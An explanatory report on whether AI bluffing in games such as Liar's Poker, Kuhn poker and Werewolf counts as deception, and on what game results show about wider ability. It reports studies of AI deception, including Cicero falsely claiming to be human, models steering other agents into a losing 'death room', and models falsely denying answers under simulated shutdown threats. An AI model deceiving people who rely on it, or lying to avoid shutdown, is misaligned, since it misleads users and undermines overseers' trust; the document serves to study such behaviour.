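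If removing the stated reason for a bluff does not change the move, that reason may still have influenced the decision, because the model may have had a second good reason that it did not mention. The researcher can test this by removing each plausible reason separately and then all of them together.

In Liar's Poker, the record of earlier rounds would be the most useful information to change. A researcher could give o3 one record in which the opponent's bids were nearly always honest and another in which half were bluffs, then ask it to respond to a bid of "three 2s" while holding the same hand in both cases. If Dewey and colleagues are right that o3 ignores past rounds, it should challenge equally often with either record.

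## Deciding whether a bluff is evidence of deception

Some researchers count poker bluffs as examples of AI deception, and others think this uses the word too broadly. Much of the disagreement is about how to define deception. An opponent may know exactly how often a player bluffs and still be misled in a particular hand, and definitions differ on whether that is deception.

### What counts as deception

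Carson (2015), in *Bluffing and Deception*, defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. This definition is close to everyday usage but hard to apply to software, because it isn't clear whether a network like Solly's has intentions.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, a survey of examples and risks, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to accomplish some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require intent, and a system can meet it without having beliefs or goals of its own.

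Ward, Everitt and colleagues keep the intention but define it by behavior. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply their definition to a small war game. A sender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and then an opponent who can't see its strength decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gains two units if it avoids an attack, plus one for making the move that suits its strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its best policy is to defend every time. The sender deceives the opponent about a claim, such as "the sender is strong", if three conditions hold:

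- **The sender intentionally causes the opponent's decision.** If the opponent were never going to attack, the sender would retreat when weak, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.
- **The opponent falsely believes the claim.** An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.
- **The sender does not believe the claim.**

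A weak sender that defends meets all three criteria. Always defending earns the sender an average of 2.9 units a game, compared with 2.8 under the honest policy, and the opponent makes the right decision 90% of the time instead of every time.

Researchers can check these conditions without looking inside the agent. But the third is easy to meet, because a sender that defends regardless of its strength does not count as believing anything about its strength.

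Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, instead compares the beliefs that different moves would produce. Let μ(θ | m) be the probability that the opponent gives to the truth, θ, after seeing move m. The move is deceptive if the player could have made another move, n, that leads to different beliefs, leaves the truth possible, and satisfies

μ(θ | m) / μ(θ′ | m) ≤ μ(θ | n) / μ(θ′ | n)

for every other possibility θ′. In other words, n would have left the opponent closer to the truth.

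Sobel distinguishes deception from lying, defined as saying something one believes to be false. A lie needs words with an accepted meaning, so a poker bet can deceive but can't be a lie. A bid in Liar's Poker does have an accepted meaning, but the bidder usually doesn't know whether it is true. When Ben bid "three 2s" without holding any, his bid had a 32% chance of being true. It misrepresented his hand, but it was a lie only if a bid also means "this is probably true". Sobel is unsure how to classify statements about probability, but would like to say that a forecaster who knows the chance of rain is 95% but reports 5% is lying.

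Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, define deception most narrowly, as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting those beliefs. They count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the player's prior information and the strategies in use, so by their definition nobody is deceived at equilibrium.

### When the opponent knows the bluffing rate

Suppose Ana plays first in Kuhn poker and follows an optimal strategy, betting every 3, a third of her 1s and none of her 2s. A quarter of her bets are bluffs. Ben holds the 2 and knows her strategy, so when she bets, he thinks there is a 25% chance that she has the 1, and calling earns him the same on average as folding. Over 100 such bets, he expects 25 bluffs and sees about 25.

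When Ana bets with the 1, though, Ben thinks it 75% likely that she has the 3. Kartik and colleagues would say that she has not deceived him, because his estimate is correct given how she plays. Sobel would say that she has, because Ben would have been closer to the truth if she had passed. She never passes with the 3, so he would have been 100% sure that she had the 1, instead of 25%. Sobel concludes that deception is compatible with equilibrium, and that it typically occurs when a player with private information mixes strategies in a zero-sum game.

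The definition Sahbane and colleagues use gives a stranger result, because it depends on what Ben does next. If he folds, he acts as though he had seen the 3, so he counts as having a false belief and Ana counts as having deceived him. If he calls, he acts as though he had seen the 1, so his belief counts as true and she hasn't deceived him. But an optimal Ben chooses between folding and calling at random, and his estimate of the chance that she is bluffing is 25% either way. The definition therefore fits this kind of game poorly, since a player can fold knowing that the bet may be a bluff.

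Sobel's definition also has a drawback, because it covers more than bluffing. Suppose Ana bets 60% of her 3s and 20% of her 1s, which is also optimal. If she passes with the 3, Ben thinks there is a 33% chance that she has it, compared with 75% if she bets. Under this definition her pass is deceptive, even though she is hiding a strong card rather than pretending to have one.

Whether a bluff counts as deception can also depend on the benchmark against which the opponent's resulting belief is compared. Sobel considers and rejects using the opponent's belief before the move. In the Kuhn example the choice makes no difference, because Ben starts at 50% and Ana's bluff moves him away from the truth. In the war game, every sender defends, so the opponent is 90% sure that the sender is strong both before and after it defends. Sobel would still call a weak sender's defense deceptive if a retreat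 would have revealed its weakness, though this seems closer to withholding information than to causing a false belief.

### When the opponent does not know it

Real opponents rarely know each other's bluffing rates. The count in Liar's Poker reveals every hand, so players can learn these rates, but only slowly. If Ben has checked 20 of Ana's bids and found five bluffs, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Each human in Solly's two-player 3x3 match played only 20 hands.

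*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies players who misjudge each other, starting from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais before landing in Normandy on D-Day. In slides from 2001, Crawford notes that standard game theory has trouble explaining lies because it assumes that players' expectations are correct. As Sobel describes the model, one player announces a move before a two-player zero-sum game. If both players are fully rational, the listener ignores the announcement, so the announcer can lie without deceiving the listener.

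Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* then adds speakers who always tell the truth or always lie, and listeners who always believe the announcement or always expect the opposite. Announcements now carry some information, and a rational speaker can profit by lying to a listener who takes them literally. In some cases, the rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves. In others, the rational players' mixed strategies protect everyone from exploitation.

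The same thing can happen in Kuhn poker. Suppose Ben wrongly thinks that only 10% of Ana's bets are bluffs, so he folds every 2. If Ana realizes this, she can bet all her 1s as well as all her 3s. Half of her bets against his 2s are then bluffs, and each time he folds he loses an average of one unit more than he would by calling. His belief is wrong on average as well as in particular hands, and she knowingly profits from it. This is deception under all the definitions above.

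Solly's games against language models are harder to classify. GPT-4.1 and o3 generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, and Solly won units from both, so it probably profited from false beliefs. This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception. But Solly uses the same policy against every opponent, so its results are not evidence that it aimed to exploit the models' mistake.

### Should lists of AI deception include poker?

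Park and colleagues list a bluff by Pluribus alongside feints by AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and broken promises by Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy. Their evidence for Pluribus is a video of a hand in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. They argue that, for reducing risk, what matters is whether people would call the behavior deceptive in a human.

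The Pluribus hand is weak evidence of deception even by the survey's own definition, which requires false beliefs to be systematic. The professionals knew that Pluribus could bluff. If they judged its bluffing rate correctly, they had no systematic false belief, however often they folded to a bluff. Meeting the definition would require evidence that they misjudged the rate.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), a collection of expert reactions to the survey, the AI researcher Michael Rovatsos objects that the rules of poker allow bluffing. To him, the important point is that human players know they can be bluffed, including by an AI opponent. Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture, argues that the systems did what they were supposed to do in settings where deception can be an advantage, and that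 the people who set their goals share the responsibility. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains a model to play the party game Werewolf, similarly defends deception in that game by comparing it to bluffing in poker.

The players' consent affects whether a bluff is wrong, but a permitted bluff can still mislead. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that is acceptable in poker, and argues that everyday life lacks the shared knowledge that bluffing is part of the game. This acceptance has limits even in poker. *Honour Among Thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a player who started a fight by lying to an opponent. The article judges the lie morally out of bounds, although it broke no formal rule and deception is integral to the game.

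Cicero is a better example of AI deception than Pluribus. Meta meant it to be largely honest, yet Park and colleagues found that it promised to defend England after planning with Germany to attack it. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, so even this is arguably part of the game. But after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, and expecting betrayal does not prepare a player for a false claim to be human. However, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than human players, although it won nearly every game.

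Poker bluffs show that an AI system can misrepresent private information when doing so helps it win. They are much weaker evidence that a system tends to mislead people who expect honesty, because Pluribus and Solly never had to choose between winning and being honest with someone who relied on them.

### Games where players invent a story

Solly chooses its bluffs from a fixed list of bids. In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, members of a hidden minority talk freely with the other players, who try to identify them. Each member has to invent a false story, remember it and keep it consistent with new evidence.

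In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had language models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. Copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. The evil team's leader, the Demon, secretly kills a player each night, and everyone votes each day on whom to execute. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. Its rating implies that it would win about 92% of games against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

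In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate privately offered to be sacrificed, so the Demon accused him and the good players executed him. A good player then used a special power to confirm he had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won. The plan depended on predicting what the good players would learn and how they would interpret it. It is stronger evidence of reasoning about beliefs than a well-timed bid, although Patel picked this game because the play was impressive.

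Win rates in these games do not measure deception well. Mirakhor (2026) asked models about their beliefs at fixed points during more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. Ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors, but not how well they deceived as impostors. Models may also avoid direct lies. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that language models in Among Us mostly equivocate.

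False statements are also harder to count in conversation than in a card game. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, relies partly on models to judge their own statements. Google DeepMind added Werewolf to its public benchmarks in 2026, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a way to test deception without real-world stakes. Both benchmarks assign some players a deceptive role, so they test how well a model deceives more than whether it would choose to.

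### Honesty without a deceptive role

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models in a game that assigns no such role. Four agents choose among three food rooms and a "death room". An agent scores two points for having a food room to itself, one for sharing it with one other agent, and none for sharing it with more. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. If everyone avoids the death room, the average score is at most 1.5, so the informed agent can gain if another agent enters it.

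Under a broad definition of deception that includes withholding information, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. Claude Opus 5 was more active, proposing the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

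When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, perhaps because silence was less useful once the others knew to ask. The models' honesty depended heavily on what the other agents knew. A model's bluffing rate in poker, where everyone expects bluffs, may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty when others are less suspicious.

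A threat can also make some models dishonest. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested whether models playing 20 Questions would falsely deny their answer under a simulated threat of shutdown. Qwen-3-235B did so in 42% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. A false denial breaks the rules of 20 Questions, unlike a bluff in poker.

### Does learning to bluff make a model less honest?

This question doesn't arise for Solly, which can only bid and challenge. There are very few relevant experiments on language models, and apparently none that trains a model to bluff in a game and then tests its honesty elsewhere.

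*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, comes closest to testing whether a model that learns to bluff in a game becomes dishonest elsewhere. They rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to betray that opponent. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one where a player decides how to divide money. This suggests that habits learned in a game can spread, but being selfish is different from being dishonest. The model also learned to take advantage of a trusting partner, whereas a poker player learns to bluff opponents who expect it.

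Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models became dishonest when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning data showed misaligned behavior. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that took some misaligned actions after reinforcement learning but showed no sign of a broadly misaligned character. That model rarely cheated successfully during training, so it may have had little bad behavior to generalize from.

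Methods for making models more honest seem to carry over into games. Casey and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B using a pattern that earlier research had linked to honesty, which reduced its deception in Four Bridges to zero. A version of the model that had received honesty training had a deception rate of 6%. These results make it more plausible that training in games could affect honesty elsewhere, but do not demonstrate it.

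Researchers could test this by training two copies of a language model on Liar's Poker. One copy would play by the usual rules, and the other would play a version in which the software rejects any bid with less than a 50% chance of being true, given the bidder's hand. Both would learn the game, but only the first would learn to make improbable bids. The researchers could then ask both copies to report on their own work to someone who has not agreed to bluffing. If the first copy made more false reports, learning to bluff would be the likely cause.

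## Judging what a game result says about ability outside the game

People who test AI agents on bluffing games usually hope that an agent that bluffs well will also do well in auctions, negotiations and other situations where each side knows something the other does not. A good game result is only indirect evidence of this, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the result.

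### The case for games

*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published by Google in August 2025, announced Game Arena, a public platform run with the data-science site Kaggle where models play each other. Google gave several reasons for testing models on games. A game has a clear winner, whereas human ratings of a model's answers are subjective. A fixed set of questions becomes less useful once models get nearly all of them right, and models may have seen the answers in training. A game gets harder as the opponents improve. Researchers can also read a model's reasoning as it plays. Google compared planning and adapting under pressure in a game to the thinking that science and business require.

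Game Arena started with chess, which has no hidden information. When Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf in February 2026, Kelly argued that people rarely have complete information when they make real decisions. A poker player has to infer the opponent's cards, adapt to their style and decide which risks are worth taking.

According to Dewey and colleagues, traders believe that Liar's Poker builds skill at bidding for government bonds, electricity and spectrum rights (licences to use radio frequencies), and that it exposes biases that would cost a trading desk money. The game does resemble a bond auction, in which a bidder has some private information, tries to infer what the others know, and can lose money by being too optimistic. But Liar's Poker players, unlike bond traders, know exactly how likely each hand is and learn from the count almost immediately whether a bid was true.

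Dewey and colleagues report this belief without testing it. Their human players' successful careers are weak evidence for it, because the researchers recruited them largely for their Wall Street experience. A proper test would compare the later auction results of good and bad Liar's Poker players who were equally good at mathematics.

Google also acknowledges in its announcement that specialised programs like the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat every frontier language model. Stockfish can't plan a business, so a high score in a game isn't enough to establish general ability.

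### What a valid test would need

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check it. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be more similar to each other than to results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

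If Liar's Poker measures strategic reasoning, models that do well at it should also do well in other games with hidden information and in simulated auctions. But if Liar's Poker scores correlate just as closely with arithmetic scores as with results in those games and auctions, the game might mostly measure arithmetic. This is a serious possibility, because o3 and GPT-4.1 approached the game largely as a probability exercise.

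Researchers often skip these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. The reviewers consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. Anyone who claims that an agent reasons strategically because it plays 3x3 Liar's Poker well needs to make the same kind of argument.

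Bluffing well in one game doesn't require strategic reasoning that is useful anywhere else, and Solly is a good example. Its network for the three-player game takes 170 numbers as input and has only about 117,000 adjustable weights. The input and output sizes depend on the format, so this network can't take a 5x5 hand as input, and Dewey and colleagues had to train another one for that game.

A low bluffing rate is equally poor evidence that an agent lacks this ability. The first player in Kuhn poker can play perfectly without ever opening with a bluff, and against some opponents bluffing is a mistake. Shadarevian and colleagues describe such a case in one of their generated games. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, so the player with the queen does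 equally well by calling or folding.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out in their reasoning. Astra then bluffed against Llama 3.3, which called every time, and Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra was rated highest across all 50 games, but on this one it scored 0.95 chips a game below the average model. A model that understood the game equally well but expected its opponents to call would have bluffed less and won more.

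### Other explanations for a good score

A language model may already know the strategy from its training data, since Kuhn published his solution in 1950. In that solution, the second player bluffs with a third of their 1s. A tester can check for this by changing a rule that affects the correct strategy. If the bet is three times the ante, neither player should bluff, and a model that still bluffs a third of the time is probably repeating what it has read. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private for the same reason, and note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's.

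Generated games are a more thorough solution, because a model is very unlikely to have seen them before. Shadarevian and colleagues also checked whether models were relying on their knowledge of poker. If they were, the overall ranking should have matched the results most closely in games that resembled Kuhn or Leduc poker. After the researchers accounted for the games' complexity, resemblance made almost no difference.

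A game result can also reflect help from the test setup. Dewey and colleagues had seven language models play Solly with and without seeing Solly's own move probabilities before each decision. Every model lost to Solly without the probabilities, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most did better when they could see them, and some finished ahead. GPT-5.4 also wrote less reasoning with this help, about 930 tokens per decision instead of 4,050. Much of the strategy came from Solly, so the improved score alone doesn't show that the model had become a better strategist.

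Dewey and colleagues argue that the models that finished ahead had added their own reasoning to the advice they were given, but most of the matches lasted 200 rounds, too few to rule out luck. The advice also came from the policy of their opponent, Solly, so it could have helped a model predict Solly's moves. The researchers found no sign of this in the summaries of the models' reasoning.

A poor setup can hide ability too. When Dewey and colleagues first connected Gemini through a protocol for AI agents, a smaller, faster model did much of the thinking, so they switched to a direct connection. Shadarevian and colleagues recorded how often their software had to replace an unreadable answer with a random move. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves, too few to affect the results much. Such records are important because Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that other benchmarks had made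 substitutions silently.

Google's point that games get harder as opponents improve has a drawback, which is that a score depends on who else is playing. A model can look strong because its opponents are weak, or because they share a habit it happens to punish, as one copy of o3 did at Solly's table. Shadarevian and colleagues adjust for the strength of the opposition by fitting

y = α_i − α_j + error

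Here y is the difference between the chips that models i and j win in a match, and each α is a model's estimated strength. A two-chip win over a weak model therefore earns a lower rating than the same win over a strong one. Llama 3.3 lost so heavily that it might have distorted the ratings, but removing it left the order of the other eleven models almost unchanged. Ranking models by wins instead of chips changed the order more, because it favoured models that often won small amounts. The rankings by wins and by chips had a correlation of 0.77.

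To reduce the effect of luck, Shadarevian and colleagues had each pair of models play every deal twice, swapping seats the second time. With more than 20,000 of these paired deals, they could separate strong models from weak ones but couldn't tell which of the top four was best. Solly's three 100-hand matches against humans are a much weaker basis for any ranking.

A model's rank also depends partly on which games happen to be chosen. Rankings based on five randomly chosen games typically had a correlation of about 0.89 with the ranking based on all 50, but in one sample out of 20 the correlation was below 0.68. With 25 games, the typical correlation was 0.97. A tester who uses only Liar's Poker has a sample of one game, and it could be one that a generally strong model plays badly.

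Finally, Solly played a much smaller game than the traders did:

| Two-player format | Possible bids | Distinct hands |
|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 18 | 10 |
| 5x5 | 50 | 126 |
| 8x10 | 160 | 24,310 |

In the full game, players have more ways to signal and mislead, and the experts' habits, such as forcing bids, may work better. Dewey and colleagues think Solly's method would extend to the 8x10 game with a better network and more computing power. Ignoring the order of the digits in a hand made the agent harder to exploit, as did combining a deeper network with larger rewards, but the published comparison is for the three-player 3x3 game. Solly's result in the 5x5 game is too imprecise to show whether its play gets better or worse as the game grows. For now, its results support claims only about small versions of Liar's Poker.

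### Do strong players stay strong in new games?

Shadarevian and colleagues have the best evidence that skill in one set of games carries over to others. Their software builds betting games from parts such as private hands, auctions and chances to peek at a card. It kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it tried, discarding those that were lopsided or had parts that rarely came into play. The researchers then rated the models on 50 of these games, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible.

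They then tested the ratings on games the models had never played. The table shows how closely the models' ranking in each new set matched their ranking in the original 50 games. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten more betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
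| Six other games, taken one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games combined | 0.95 |

The researchers fixed their predictions for the ten betting games before any matches began, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. The last six games were three card games, a board game with hidden information, a repeated market and a contract negotiation.

These correlations are impressive but easy to overinterpret, because the models varied so much in ability. If a ranking of the ten models in the last six games correctly separated the best five from the worst five but ordered each group at random, its average correlation with the true order would still be 0.76. The combined result of 0.95 is clearly better. However, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly tied in both the original games and the new ones, so the ratings did not help in choosing between them.

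The models that did well might have been better at everything. To check this, the researchers compared the results of the six games with the ranking on LMArena, a general leaderboard of language models, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they held the LMArena score fixed, the original game ratings still predicted the new results, with a correlation of 0.90. This is evidence of discriminant validity, since the games seem to measure something that a general leaderboard misses. With only ten models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

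The ability that carries over may have little to do with bluffing. The strongest models' lead over the weakest was 1.9 chips a game larger in games where the best move depended most on later events than in games where it depended on them least. The lead shrank in games where the best move depended more on who the opponent was. Planning therefore seems to explain the frontier models' advantage better than reading opponents, at least when each match is a single deal against a stranger.

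Even within the negotiation, models' ratings correlated more strongly with how much they earned for themselves (0.82) than with how much value the two sides created together (0.54). A company choosing a model to negotiate with long-term suppliers might care more about the value created together.

All these tests were two-player games built with the same software. Each came with a written rulebook, which many negotiations lack, though an auction might have one. The study is therefore much better evidence of how an agent will play unfamiliar games than of how it will perform at work.

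### Does practising games improve other reasoning?

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on games makes a language model better at other tasks. They trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

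| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4, achieving most of the gain from training on all three games. So practising a tiny bluffing game can improve a model's results in mathematics.

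Only the base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, and the results table has no margins of error. A base model may improve partly because any rewarded practice teaches it to work step by step and give its answer in a usable form.

Liu and colleagues showed that the type of practice matters. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped less than self-play, although the model's win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5%. The researchers think the model had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play. If so, a model's win rate against one opponent can rise without a matching improvement elsewhere.

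They also used GPT-4.1 to look for common methods in the models' reasoning. Late in training, the models broke problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. Both habits are useful, but neither requires thinking about what an opponent believes.

Truth and Deception, a game the models had not practised, tests bluffing more directly. Liu and colleagues compared three copies of a model, each trained on a single game. Against the other two copies, the poker specialist won 45% of the time, the noughts-and-crosses specialist 49% and the negotiation specialist 56%. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three won between 80% and 83%, up from 50% for the untrained base model. Practice on any of the games seems to have helped about equally, even though noughts and crosses involves no bluffing. An ordinary instruction-tuned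 model won 76% without this training.

Training on results alone can even reduce a model's written reasoning. In most games one seat has an advantage, so a model may win or lose because of where it sits. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each result the average for that game and seat. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. When they applied the correction, the model kept reasoning and its score rose from 40% to 47%. Researchers therefore need to check whether a model trained on wins and losses still writes out its reasoning.

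### Best performance and reliable performance

Game scores are usually averages, which can hide rare but serious mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four related questions. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the questions in a group, their average fell to 86%.

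The drop is partly simple arithmetic. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent try, its chances over four tries are

at least one right: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

all four right: p⁴

At p = 0.9, the first figure is 99.99% and the second is 66%, so the same model can look almost perfect or fairly unreliable depending on which figure a researcher reports. Kelly and colleagues built their groups from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so their failure rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general.

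Bluffing games need a different measure of reliability, because a good player may choose different moves in the same position, and always choosing the same one could be a weakness. The quality of the moves should stay constant, and researchers can measure it by how much worse each move is than the best one available.

Shadarevian and colleagues made this calculation for 24 games they had solved. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1% of its decisions. The frontier models as a group gave up nothing in 93% of their decisions on the hardest games, although the researchers could score only two of those games. If mistakes were independent, a player who avoided them 99.1% of the time would have a 91% chance of making ten decisions in a row without one, compared with 48% for a player who avoided them 93% of the time.

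Astra was reliable in this sense without randomising much. The researchers gave it the same prompt ten times in positions where an equilibrium player would mix moves, and it changed its answer in only 9% of those positions. A perfect exploiter could have gained only about 0.02 chips a deal from this predictability. Predictability might hurt Astra more in a game with many more bids, or against an opponent with time to study its play.

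Mistakes are also more damaging in some settings than in others. Nobody can lose more than two units in a round of three-player Liar's Poker, so average winnings are a reasonable summary of how well an agent plays. In a bond auction, one absurd bid could wipe out the profit from hundreds of good ones. A trading desk would need to know about an agent's worst bids as well as its average profit before relying on it.

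### Matching results to claims

To support a claim about auctions, researchers would have to test agents in auctions. They could rank several models by their Liar's Poker results, use the ranking to predict how the models will do in a simulated bond sale, and compare those predictions with ones based on a maths test. If the maths test predicted the results equally well, the bluffing game would have added nothing to the prediction. Without a test in auctions, each type of game result supports a narrower claim, and only with the right controls.

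| Result | Claim it can support | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate or units won | The agent beats these opponents at this size of game | Enough rounds for a narrow margin of error, the same deals with seats swapped, and several types of opponent |
| Bluffing rate | The agent misrepresents its hand this often in these situations | A definition fixed in advance, separate counts by hand and earlier bids, and the full range of optimal rates |
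| Exploitability | An opponent that studies the agent can win at least this much | A newly trained exploiter for each version of the agent, or an exact best response if the game is small enough |
| Adaptation | The agent changes its play in response to an opponent's habits | The same hands and seats against opponents with different habits, with and without the record of earlier rounds |
| Reasoning trace | The stated reason influenced the move | Repeated replays without that reason, and others without an irrelevant detail |
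| Similar ranking in unfamiliar games | The agents differ in an ability that is useful in more than one game | Predictions fixed before play, and a comparison with a general-ability score |
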